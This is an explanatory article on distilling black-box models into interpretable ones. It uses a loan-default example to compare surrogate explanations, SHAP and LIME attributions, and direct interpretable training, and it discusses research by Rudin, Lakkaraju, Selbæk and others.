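# Replacing black-box models with interpretable ones by distillation

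## What it means to replace a black box by distillation

In machine learning, distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Developers mostly use it to get a smaller, faster copy of a model that is expensive to run. The copy can also be a different kind of model that a person can read in full, such as a decision tree with a dozen branches. When an organisation puts a readable copy into service and retires the original, it has replaced a black box with an interpretable model.

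### The terms, in one loan model

Suppose a lender estimates each applicant's chance of default from four features: income, the debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments), the number of missed payments in the past two years, and years in the current job. The lender's model adds up the outputs of 600 decision trees. The lender declines anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%.

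This model is a black box, meaning that a person can't follow its computation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions that are too complicated to comprehend and for functions that their owners keep secret. A lender that buys its scores from another company may therefore be relying on a black box even if the scoring formula is short.

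An interpretable model, or glass-box model, is one whose whole computation a person can read and follow. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) report in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that the literature recognises only a few such forms: decision trees, rules and linear models. Even a model in one of these forms can be too large to follow, such as a tree with 5,000 leaves, and researchers commonly use size as a rough measure of readability. Rudin adds that the right measure depends on the domain, so no single definition works everywhere.

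To distil the lender's model, a developer collects a set of applications (the transfer set), runs the 600 trees on each one, and trains a new model on the resulting estimates. The 600-tree model is the teacher and the new model is the student. Suppose that the student is a small decision tree, written out here with one row per leaf:

| Missed payments | Debt-to-income ratio | Years in current job | Estimated chance of default | Decision |
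|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | any | any | 18% | decline |
| 0 or 1 | above 40% | under 2 | 12% | decline |
| 0 or 1 | above 40% | 2 or more | 7% | approve |
| 0 or 1 | 40% or less | any | 3% | approve |

Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on a specified set of inputs. If the two models make the same decision on 9,400 of 10,000 loan applications, the student's fidelity on those applications is 94%. This figure does not depend on whether the borrowers later repaid. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) also separates agreement with a model from accuracy on observed outcomes, and defines every fidelity figure relative to a specified distribution of inputs. A student that matches the teacher on salaried applicants may differ from it on self-employed ones.

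An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the decision. Researchers often confuse faithfulness with fidelity. For example, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls agreement between two models' outputs "output faithfulness". The difference matters because a student can match nearly all of the teacher's outputs while computing them differently. In the example, the student's tree doesn't use income. The teacher may well use it, but low income tends to go with high debt ratios and missed payments, so the tree can leave it out and lose little fidelity. Telling an applicant that her income played no part is therefore truthful if the tree made the decision, but may be false if the teacher did.

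### Keeping the teacher in service

The lender could keep running the 600 trees and use the student only to explain them to applicants and regulators. The student would then be a surrogate explanation, which is what much of the field means by distillation. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, define model distillation as training a "white-box" model to mimic a neural network in order to identify the rules or features behind the network's outputs. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) lists distillation as a post-hoc technique, alongside LIME, which, like SHAP, scores the features behind a single prediction after the model has made it.

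One use of a surrogate is to audit a model that the auditor cannot open. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) studied the ratings that Lending Club, an online peer-to-peer lender, gave to its loans. Their method trains one readable model on the ratings and another of the same form on the loans' actual outcomes. If the two models treat a feature differently, the auditor has a reason to investigate it. To check the method, they tried it on a published formula for predicting weapon possession in New York police stops, which gives weights of 3, 1 and 1 to three features. The readable model trained to imitate the formula recovered those weights and gave zero to everything else. But both the formula and the model were simple sums, and there is no guarantee that a small tree will recover the workings of 600 larger ones.

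Rudin's general objection is that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a copy that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. Exact copies do exist for tree ensembles. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes Vidal and Schiffer's method for compiling any random forest or boosted ensemble into a single, functionally identical tree. But even the smallest such tree may be far too large to read, and a student that people can read will usually disagree with its teacher on some cases. Rudin notes that with 90% agreement, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. In the loan example, an applicant whom the teacher declines and the student approves would receive reasons for approval even though her loan was declined.

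A model can match a black box's output and still use different features. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a linear model can use race to approximate a score computed without it.

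A surrogate can also make the opposite error and omit a feature that the black box uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen even at perfect fidelity. Their proof takes two features, *x₁* and *x₂*, that are always equal in the data. The black box outputs 1 when *x₂* is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs 1 when *x₁* is at least zero. The two models therefore agree on every case in the data, although they have no feature in common.

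They then tested the effect on people. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and fitted three surrogates that agreed with it on 97% to 99% of held-out cases. Forty-one law students each saw either the model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw a surrogate that left out race and gender and included prior jail terms and missed court dates. Only about ten people saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Fidelity could not have helped the students detect the omission, since all three surrogates had nearly the same score.

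*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar gap for language models. When researchers study an open model as a proxy for a closed one, the two may make the same predictions but rely on different parts of the input.

### Putting the student in the teacher's place

In a replacement, the lender switches off the 600 trees and runs every application through the four rows of the table. For example, the lender declines an applicant with one missed payment, a debt-to-income ratio of 45% and one year in her job because her ratio is above 40% and she has been in the job for less than two years. Those conditions are the whole calculation, so the lender can now tell her truthfully that her income played no part. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) distinguishes post-hoc explanation, which is an estimate, from glass-box explanation,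 which is identical to the model's calculation.

The explanation is exact only about the model, so the table does not establish that staying in a job causes people to repay their loans. Replacing the model also does not remove a pattern that the student has copied from the teacher. If a court had adopted Lakkaraju and Bastani's most trusted surrogate, anyone could have seen which features decided each case, and race and gender would not have been among them. But the surrogate agreed with the old model on 98.2% of test cases, so the court would have kept making almost all the same decisions. Readable rules make such a problem easier to find and argue about, but checking them for forbidden features is not a sufficient test of fairness.

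The main risk is now bad decisions, whereas a faulty surrogate misleads its readers. A faulty replacement refuses loans to people who would have repaid and grants them to people who will not, and this can happen even when its fidelity is high. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then trained a linear student on the network's predictions. The student matched the network with an R² of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, the student 0.67, and a linear model trained directly on the costs 0.78. A developer who wanted a linear model would therefore have done better to train it on the actual costs. This is one dataset and one very simple form of student, but it shows that a fidelity score cannot replace a test on outcomes.

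In return, the lender gets a fixed model. Staff, auditors and regulators can read its four rows once, before the lender uses it, and dispute any that look wrong. The explanation of each decision is then the row the application falls into. Finding that row takes almost no work, and the explanation is the same for everyone who looks it up, for as long as the model is in service.

Not every method in which a student makes the predictions has this property. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, fit a new linear student for every case. The fit gives more weight to training examples for which the teacher's predictions are close to its prediction for the new case, and it also pulls the student towards that prediction. The student alone then makes the final prediction. On a dataset of cars' fuel economy, the method had a squared error of 5.59, close to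 the teacher's 5.25 and far below the 10.81 of a single linear model. But a lender using it would have as many models as applicants, and would have to run the teacher for each of them. An applicant could read her own coefficients, but explaining why they differ from her neighbour's would require explaining the black box. Guidotti and colleagues call this kind of understanding local, because it covers a single decision. A replacement in the sense used here is what they call global, meaning that a person can follow the model's whole logic.

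### Extracting rules for a network, or by means of one

The difference between describing a model and replacing it is an old one, and researchers have often blurred it. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, examined work on extracting if-then rules from neural networks. Researchers there judged a set of rules by its fidelity, its accuracy, its consistency across training runs and its comprehensibility, and tried to do well on all four. Zhou pointed out that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Write *f_N* for the network, *f_R* for the rules and *h* for the correct answer:

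$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)]$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)]$$

When the network wrongly predicts that an applicant will default, rules that make the same prediction gain fidelity but lose accuracy, while rules that predict repayment do the opposite. Rules with 100% fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network, but several of the studies that Zhou cites found extracted rules that generalised better than the network they came from.

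Zhou responded by separating two goals. The goal of rule extraction *for* neural networks is to understand the network. Accuracy on the task is then irrelevant, and rules that outperform the network are even a drawback because they hide its mistakes. The goal of rule extraction *using* neural networks is to produce an accurate and readable model, and the network is a tool for producing it. Zhou argued that fidelity should not count when assessing such a model.

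Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent*, applied the argument to current research on explainable AI and extended it to agents, which act repeatedly in a changing environment. In Bewley's view, a developer who wants a readable agent can treat the black box as a "stepping stone" and discard it for good, but if the aim is to understand the black box, the student is a "scientific instrument" and should not be considered for deployment. Bewley sees no coherent middle ground between these aims.

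This seems right as a goal, but it is too strict about the means. A lender finds out whether a loan will default only after months or years, and never finds out for the applicants it declined. The teacher can estimate the risk for all of them immediately. Agreement with a good teacher may be the best early evidence that a student's decisions will be good, and a lender may have reasons for not wanting many decisions to change at once. So fidelity is worth measuring in a replacement, as long as the developer lets the student differ from the teacher where outcomes show that the teacher is wrong.

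### How the method developed

Zhou traces rule extraction to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant devised a way to extract logical rules from a simple network. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a network, without access to its internals. On four datasets, its trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, the reverse of Eshbaugh's result. On heart disease, TREPAN's trees were right 81.8% of the time, against 71.0% for the standard tree algorithm C4.5 and 84.5% for the networks. A separate line of work aimed to reduce the memory and computing power that large models need. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles into smaller, faster models for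 devices where both are scarce, such as handhelds and hearing aids. Here the student replaced the teacher, but nobody needed to be able to read it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) developed this approach under the name distillation, training the student on "soft targets", the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer. In the loan example, the student would learn from an estimate of 7% rather than just "approve". On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after training with soft targets from a large network, which itself made 67. Hinton and colleagues also found that adding the correct labels to the student's training helped, since a small model cannot match its teacher exactly and does better when its deviations lean towards the correct answer. Replacing a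 black box with an interpretable model combines the two lines of work, because the student is readable, as in rule extraction, and is used instead of the teacher, as in compression. Making a model smaller does not by itself make it readable. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes that pruning and similar techniques produce a smaller or faster black box.

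## What replacement gains and loses against explaining a black box afterwards

A lender that keeps its 600 trees can still give applicants reasons for its decisions. The usual method is post-hoc attribution, in which a separate procedure scores how much each feature contributed after each decision is made. The most widely used procedures are SHAP and LIME, whose original papers have over 100,000 citations according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026).

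Attribution doesn't change the lender's decisions, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Replacement changes some decisions, but it makes the explanations exact, and producing them takes almost no extra work. How worthwhile replacement is depends on how much less accurate the readable model is and how inadequate the attributions are.

### How SHAP and LIME score a prediction

SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. The players are the features. The payoff is the gap between the model's output for this applicant and its average output over some background rows, usually a sample of past applications. A coalition *S* is a set of features that keep the applicant's values while all the others take their values from the background rows, and *v(S)* is the model's average output under that arrangement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting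 Model Predictions*, give feature *i* the score

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features. The bracket holds the change in output when feature *i* joins the coalition. The fraction weights these changes so that the score is an average over every order in which the features could join.

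The calculation is short for the lender's four-row tree. The applicant with one missed payment, a debt-to-income ratio of 45% and one year in her job has an estimated risk of 12%. The background is a single past applicant with no missed payments, a ratio of 30%, five years in the job and an estimated risk of 3%. Income and missed payments never change the output in this comparison, so both score zero. If the debt ratio changes first, from 30% to 45%, the estimate rises from 3% to 7%, and then to 12% when time in the job changes from five years to one. If time in the job changes first, the estimate stays at 3%, and then rises to 12% when the debt ratio changes. Averaged over the two orders, the debt ratio adds 6.5 percentage points and time in the job adds 2.5, which together make up the gap of 9 points.

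Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the gap (local accuracy), and a feature that is absent from the input scores zero. A feature's score also doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.

LIME fits a small linear model around the case. It generates many altered copies of the application, runs the black box *f* on each copy *z*, and chooses the linear model *g* that minimises

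$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight *π_x(z)* shrinks as the copy gets further from the real application *x*, and the penalty *Ω(g)* keeps the number of features in *g* small. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation, and they depend on how quickly the weights shrink. If LIME uses only copies very close to the applicant above, they all fall in the same row of the tree and get the same 12%, so all the coefficients are zero. With a wider neighbourhood, some copies cross the 40% threshold, and the debt ratio gets a positive coefficient.

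Lundberg and Lee show that the two methods are closely related. Their Kernel SHAP solves LIME's regression problem with no penalty and with weights that make the answer equal the Shapley values. For a coalition of size *s* out of *M* features, the weight is

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.05, and a coalition of ten has a weight of about one millionth. LIME's own weights are chosen by judgement, so its scores may not sum to the prediction.

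### The cost of an explanation

Twenty features have just over a million possible coalitions, so Kernel SHAP takes a sample of them. The documentation of SHAP's Python library sets the default at twice the number of features plus 2,048, which is 2,088 coalitions for 20 features. For each coalition, the library runs the model once on every background row. With 100 background rows, explaining one application therefore takes

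$$2{,}088 \times 100 = 208{,}800 \text{ model calls.}$$

If each call takes a millisecond and the calls run one after another, the applicant's explanation takes about three and a half minutes. Since version 0.47.0, the default settings keep only the top ten features, so at least half of the 20 scores will be zero unless the user changes those settings.

An additive student stores each feature's curve as a table. To score an application, it looks up one value for each of the 20 features and adds them to a constant. Those 20 values are also the explanation, so explaining the decision takes no extra computation.

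The heights of the student's curves at the applicant's values are the student's own SHAP values, apart from a constant shift for each curve. When a model is a plain sum, adding feature *i* to any coalition changes the average output by the same amount, which is the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height over the background rows. The order in which features are added makes no difference, so there is no need to sample orders. An R package from ModelOriented uses this shortcut for additive models. According to its release notes, the results are identical to Kernel SHAP's but "exponentially faster".

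For a black box, 208,800 calls is at the high end. SHAP's *Permutation explainer* page describes a method that needs fewer, which the library now uses by default for tables with too many features for an exact calculation. It adds the features one at a time in a random order, then goes through the same order in reverse. According to the documentation, each cycle takes 2 × (20 + 1) evaluations per background row, or 4,200 calls in this example. One cycle gives exact SHAP values if the model has no interactions among three or more features. An older interface to the method runs ten cycles by default, or 42,000 calls.

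The lender in the example would not need this sampling. The TreeSHAP method calculates exact SHAP values for tree ensembles directly from the branches of the trees, and it can easily handle 600 trees.

For other black boxes, an organisation can train an explainer once and reuse it. Rawal and colleagues fit a single additive model to outputs that the black box has already produced. During training they hide random subsets of the features, so that the curves still add up to a sensible guess when some features are missing. They tested it, without a graphics processor, on a language model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts. The explainer was faster than SHAP even for the first case, taking 1,160 seconds including training, while SHAP took 1,320 seconds per explanation on average. Each later explanation from the trained model took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

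Savings in time and money are therefore a weaker argument for replacement than the comparison with Kernel SHAP suggests. They matter most when the black box is slow or expensive to run, since it stays in use with any explainer. They also matter when a company charges for each call to its model. By default, SHAP makes 500 extra calls per explanation and LIME makes 5,000, according to Rawal and colleagues.

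A fast explainer can also measure something other than how much the black box uses a feature. Rule of Thumb scores a feature by how much its value helps to predict the black box's output, so a feature can score highly even if the black box never received it. Rawal and colleagues treat this as an advantage. In a test of a system that used a commercial language model to filter résumés, they added the candidates' race, gender and political orientation to the data and found that none of them mattered much. But a lender that has to state why it refused a loan could name a feature that its model doesn't use. ProPublica's linear model may have made the same error about COMPAS.

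### Whether a faithful explanation has to equal the model

Lundberg and Lee begin their account of SHAP by remarking that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Rudin goes further, objecting that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one could replace the black box.

This argument works well against a surrogate that claims to describe the whole model, such as a small tree fitted to imitate 600 larger trees. An exact copy of the model that is too large to read doesn't refute the argument, because people couldn't use that copy as an explanation either.

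The argument is weaker against narrower statements. Suppose the lender changes the applicant's debt ratio from 45% to 38%, runs its 600 trees again, and sees the estimated risk fall from 12% to 8%, below the 10% limit. It can truthfully tell her that it would have approved her application at a ratio of 38%, without anyone having to inspect the trees. An exact SHAP score is also a true statement about an average over coalitions and background rows. Both statements are true even though they leave out most of the model. Rudin partly allows for this by proposing that people call such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

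It then matters whether the omitted part was important. Rudin gives the example of an image classifier with heat maps of the areas it relies on. The map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Each map may accurately show which areas the network uses, but neither explains why it would choose one label over the other.

The SHAP scores for the loan applicant have the same weakness. They give 6.5 points to the debt ratio and 2.5 to time in the job, but they don't show that the threshold is 40% or that time in the job only matters above it. The tree shows both. So Rudin's conclusion holds for staff or regulators who want to check the lender's whole policy before it takes effect, but a black box can be good enough for an applicant who wants one true and useful fact about her own case.

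Rudin also describes benefits of a readable model that no attribution provides. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves. A judge who could see how much the model adds for, say, a previous offence would have some basis for deciding how much to add for the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If the people who enter them get 1% wrong, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. A four-row tree needs three inputs, so there are fewer chances for error.

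### What attributions leave open about the next decision

Applicants usually want to know what would change the result. An attribution doesn't reliably show this, because a feature with a high positive score doesn't necessarily raise the risk, and the model may still use a feature with a score of zero. In the loan example, missed payments scored zero, but one more missed payment would have moved the applicant into the top row of the table and raised her estimated risk to 18%.

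Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general, with a theorem that covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background. It is linear if, when a model adds up one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, meet both conditions.

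Imagine a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near this case, for example that the estimated risk rises with income or that it falls. The user's sensitivity is the rate of correct answers when one description is true, and the specificity is the rate when the other is true, each taken for the worst model of its kind. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any rule the user might follow,

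$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin does equally well.

In a model with one feature, the feature's SHAP score is the model's output minus its average output. If the estimated risk is 8% at an income of $40,000 and the average is also 8%, the score is zero whether the risk is rising, falling or flat at that income. With more features, a sufficiently flexible model can combine any shape near the applicant with any score, because the score also depends on how the model behaves far from the applicant.

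The theorem applies to model families that can represent functions made of straight pieces, such as neural networks, but not to linear models, for which every method Bilodeau and colleagues tested gives the right answer. They also prove that, for a much simpler family of curves, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models.

A worst-case theorem could be too pessimistic about models that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the model's gradient sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on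 the three image datasets.

Their remedy is to query the model directly, as in the example of the 38% debt ratio. Testing one specific change takes a single call. They estimate that a broader search, to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether small changes in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, takes about 20,000 calls, assuming that the output cannot change faster than the inputs.

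An organisation that keeps its black box can therefore give reliable advice on what an applicant should change, but it should get that advice by querying the model directly, not from SHAP scores. A readable student makes these queries unnecessary, because the applicant can see from the table that a debt ratio of 40% or less would cut her estimated risk to 3%, and that a second year in the job would cut it to 7%. A score from an additive student is as ambiguous as any other, since a curve's height at one point doesn't show its slope, but the reader can see the whole curve.

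### Stability

Two people who compute a SHAP explanation of the same decision can get different answers. One cause is sampling, because different random sets of coalitions give slightly different scores. Another is the choice of background. If the past applicant in the loan example had a debt ratio of 50% instead of 30%, his estimated risk would be 7%. Moving from 50% to 45% would not change the tree's prediction, so the debt ratio's score would drop from 6.5 points to zero, and time in the job would account for all 5 points of the new gap. Both explanations are correct, but each compares the applicant with a different past applicant, and someone who received both would reasonably be confused.

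Explanations can also shift when the input barely changes. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. They added slight noise to cases from a dataset on malnutrition in Madagascar and scored how similar the explanations stayed, with 1 meaning no change. For a random forest, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. For a neural network, where they had to use Kernel SHAP, SHAP scored 0.694 and LIME 0.738. They attributed SHAP's advantage on trees to TreeSHAP's exact calculation, which has no sampling noise. The dataset has only 253 records and they audited 30 cases, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

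An auditor who cannot query the black box often trains a mimic model on its recorded decisions and computes SHAP values for the mimic, so the explanation also depends on the choice of mimic. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings that The Markup, a news organisation, had carried out this way. They trained two random forests with different settings. Both predicted Amazon's choices with 69% accuracy, but their SHAP scores ranked the features differently. A company that disliked the result of such an audit could blame the choice of mimic.

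A deployed student model gives the same explanation for the same application every time, and nobody has to choose background data. Its explanations can still change abruptly between similar applicants. Applicants with debt ratios of 39.9% and 40.1% fall into different rows of the tree, so they get different reasons and may get different decisions. But that jump is part of the lender's policy, and people who dislike it can argue for changing the policy. A sampled attribution can jump even when the black box has not changed its treatment of the applicant.

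### Deliberate deception

Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that the owner of a discriminatory model can make its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless without changing its decisions about real people. This matters most when a regulator relies on explanations to approve a model.

Two recent replies offer partial defences. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score and found that the product exposed the hidden bias in more of their tests than either score alone. This was a small replication project, and they acknowledge that nobody had tried an attack designed for the combined score. Rawal and colleagues tested Rule of Thumb in ten experiments on lending and criminal-justice models built to conceal their reliance on race or gender. It ranked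 the concealed feature first in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment, while SHAP and LIME did so in no more than 5%, with one exception. Rule of Thumb has an advantage here because it uses only the model's decisions on real cases. But the attack was designed to fool SHAP and LIME, so these results don't show how Rule of Thumb would perform against an attack designed to fool it.

Auditing post-hoc explanations may never be a complete defence against unfair models. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 proof that owners can disguise an unfair model, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model itself. The survey concludes that such audits can still be useful, but that they can guarantee only so much.

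Replacement lets the auditor inspect the model. If the lender hands over its tree, the auditor can see which features the tree uses and recompute a sample of past decisions to confirm that the lender used that tree to make them. A readable model can still discriminate through features that correlate with race or gender, but its owner cannot hide which features those are.

### The case for keeping the black box

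Selbæk and Hammer (2026) give the best recent evidence for keeping a black box and explaining it, in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that an accurate description of what a model does with each feature should be enough to reconstruct its predictions. They tested this on 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets, using random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines as the black boxes.

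Besides SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer tested two methods that draw a curve for each feature. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction if every case had a given value of the feature and kept its values for the other features. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the changes in the prediction over many narrow intervals of the feature, which avoids unrealistic combinations of values. SHAP and LIME produce scores for single cases, so they sorted the scores by feature value into 20 groups, averaged each group and joined the averages into a curve. To predict a new case, they added up the heights of the curves at its feature values, plus a constant, which was the only thing they fitted.

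The table shows results on the real datasets. The first three columns of figures give the R² between the rebuilt predictions and the black box's own, on cases held back from training. "Shuffled" means each curve's heights were randomly reassigned to different feature values, and "Rescaled" means each curve was multiplied by a fitted number. The last column measures how well the rebuilt predictor, without rescaling, predicts the real outcomes.

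| Explanation | R² as given | R² shuffled | R² rescaled | AUC on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

The shuffled curves' negative R² means they predicted worse than always guessing the average. This confirms that the scores depend on the content of the explanations. LIME's large gain from rescaling suggests that it gets the shapes of the effects roughly right but makes them too small. The difference between ALE and PDP is too small to be meaningful.

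In a further control, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the black box's own predictions within each of the 20 groups and rescaled the resulting curves, without using any explanation method. These curves reached an R² of 0.781, against 0.823 for SHAP. The attributions therefore add something, but a simple average of the model's outputs recovers most of what they show about its overall behaviour.

SHAP's lead over PDP depends on whether the features are independent. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when they are, the sum of the PDP curves is the best additive summary of the model, missing only what no sum of one-feature curves could represent. On the five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP, as the proof predicts. On the real datasets, where features depend on each other, SHAP did better on 12 out of 13.

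An organisation that relies on explanations also needs a way to check them, and Selbæk and Hammer found that several established checks are unreliable. They damaged explanations by known amounts and recorded how often each quality measure scored the intact version higher. Their own measure did so 96.7% of the time, and an existing one called faithfulness correlation did so 98.0% of the time. Two measures that reward short or concentrated explanations did so only about a third of the time, so they usually scored the damaged version higher. Checking that the SHAP scores for a case sum to the right total would not help, because real SHAP scores always do and invented scores can too.

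The comparison with interpretable models covers only the eight of 13 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, because it uses AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes and 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the owner of an accurate black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown. They present this as evidence against Rudin's position, but accept that it cannot settle whether a model can be audited or whether people can contest its decisions.

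The AUC figures support a claim about the task as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about the reasons given to one applicant. An average R² of 0.798 leaves about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions unexplained, so the explanation may miss why the black box refused an applicant with an unusual combination of features. If an additive model made the decisions instead, the same test would give an R² of 1, because its curves are the whole model.

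Selbæk and Hammer defend the reliability of the explanations by estimating that dependence between features reduces R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of tabular data. That estimate comes from a synthetic dataset with mild correlations. On their real datasets, rescaling the PDP curves raised the R² from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%, which suggests that the curves were much further off than the estimate implies. They also left out one real dataset because PDP failed so badly on one of its models that the result dominated the averages, though they acknowledge that it was the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

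Selbæk and Hammer's rebuilt predictors are also a crude form of distillation, because each is an additive model made entirely from a black box's explanations. The study doesn't pursue this connection or propose deploying the predictors, but with SHAP the rebuilt predictor came within 0.005 of the additive model trained on real outcomes.

The black box scored 0.017 higher than that additive model, so out of every thousand pairs of one positive and one negative case, it ranked about 17 more correctly. On these datasets, an organisation would give up roughly that much accuracy to get exact explanations. The loss might be smaller for a model with terms for pairs of features, which the study did not include, and Rudin disputes that there is usually any loss when the data are well structured.

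## Whether to distil at all or train an interpretable model directly

The lender already knows which of its past loans defaulted, so it could train a small decision tree directly on those outcomes without building the black box. Direct training is simpler, and the resulting model cannot inherit a teacher's mistakes. Distillation is worth the extra work only if the black box is more accurate than the best interpretable model trained directly, and if a student can retain some of that extra accuracy.

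### The claim that readable models lose little

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables with naturally meaningful columns such as income or prior arrests. On such data, after good preprocessing, logistic regression and short rule lists often predict about as well as neural networks, boosted trees and random forests. Rudin and Carlson (2019) make a stronger claim in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, that an analyst can "pretty much always" find a model that is both accurate and interpretable.

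Rudin's main example is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, but COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand. Rudin also cites stronger evidence from comparisons in which standard machine-learning methods predict reoffending no better than interpretable ones.

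Rudin also argues that interpretable models help analysts find and correct mistakes. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Analysts made larger gains by reading a model, noticing errors in the data or false assumptions, and correcting them. This is a good reason to fit a readable model early, but a weaker reason to deploy one, since the lender could retrain a black box on the corrected data.

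### The Rashomon-set argument

There is also a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. On many datasets, a large number of different models predict almost equally well. Write *L(f)* for the error of a model *f*, and *f\** for the best model in a large family *F*, such as all ensembles of up to 600 trees. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance *θ* of the best:

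$$R(\theta) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta \,\}$$

The Rashomon set is named after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and its models differ widely, at least one of them is probably simple.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives conditions under which the Rashomon set must contain a simple model. The distance between two models is how much their predictions differ. If the Rashomon set contains every model within a distance *r* of some model *g*, and every model in *F* has a simple model within *r* of it, then the simple model within *r* of *g* is in the Rashomon set. If these conditions hold and the lender sets *θ* at one percentage point, some small tree makes at most one more error per 100 applications than the best ensemble.

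People can rarely check these conditions, because the Rashomon set of a large family is too big to list. Semenova and colleagues suggest that if several very different learning algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large, and searching for a simple model is worth the effort.

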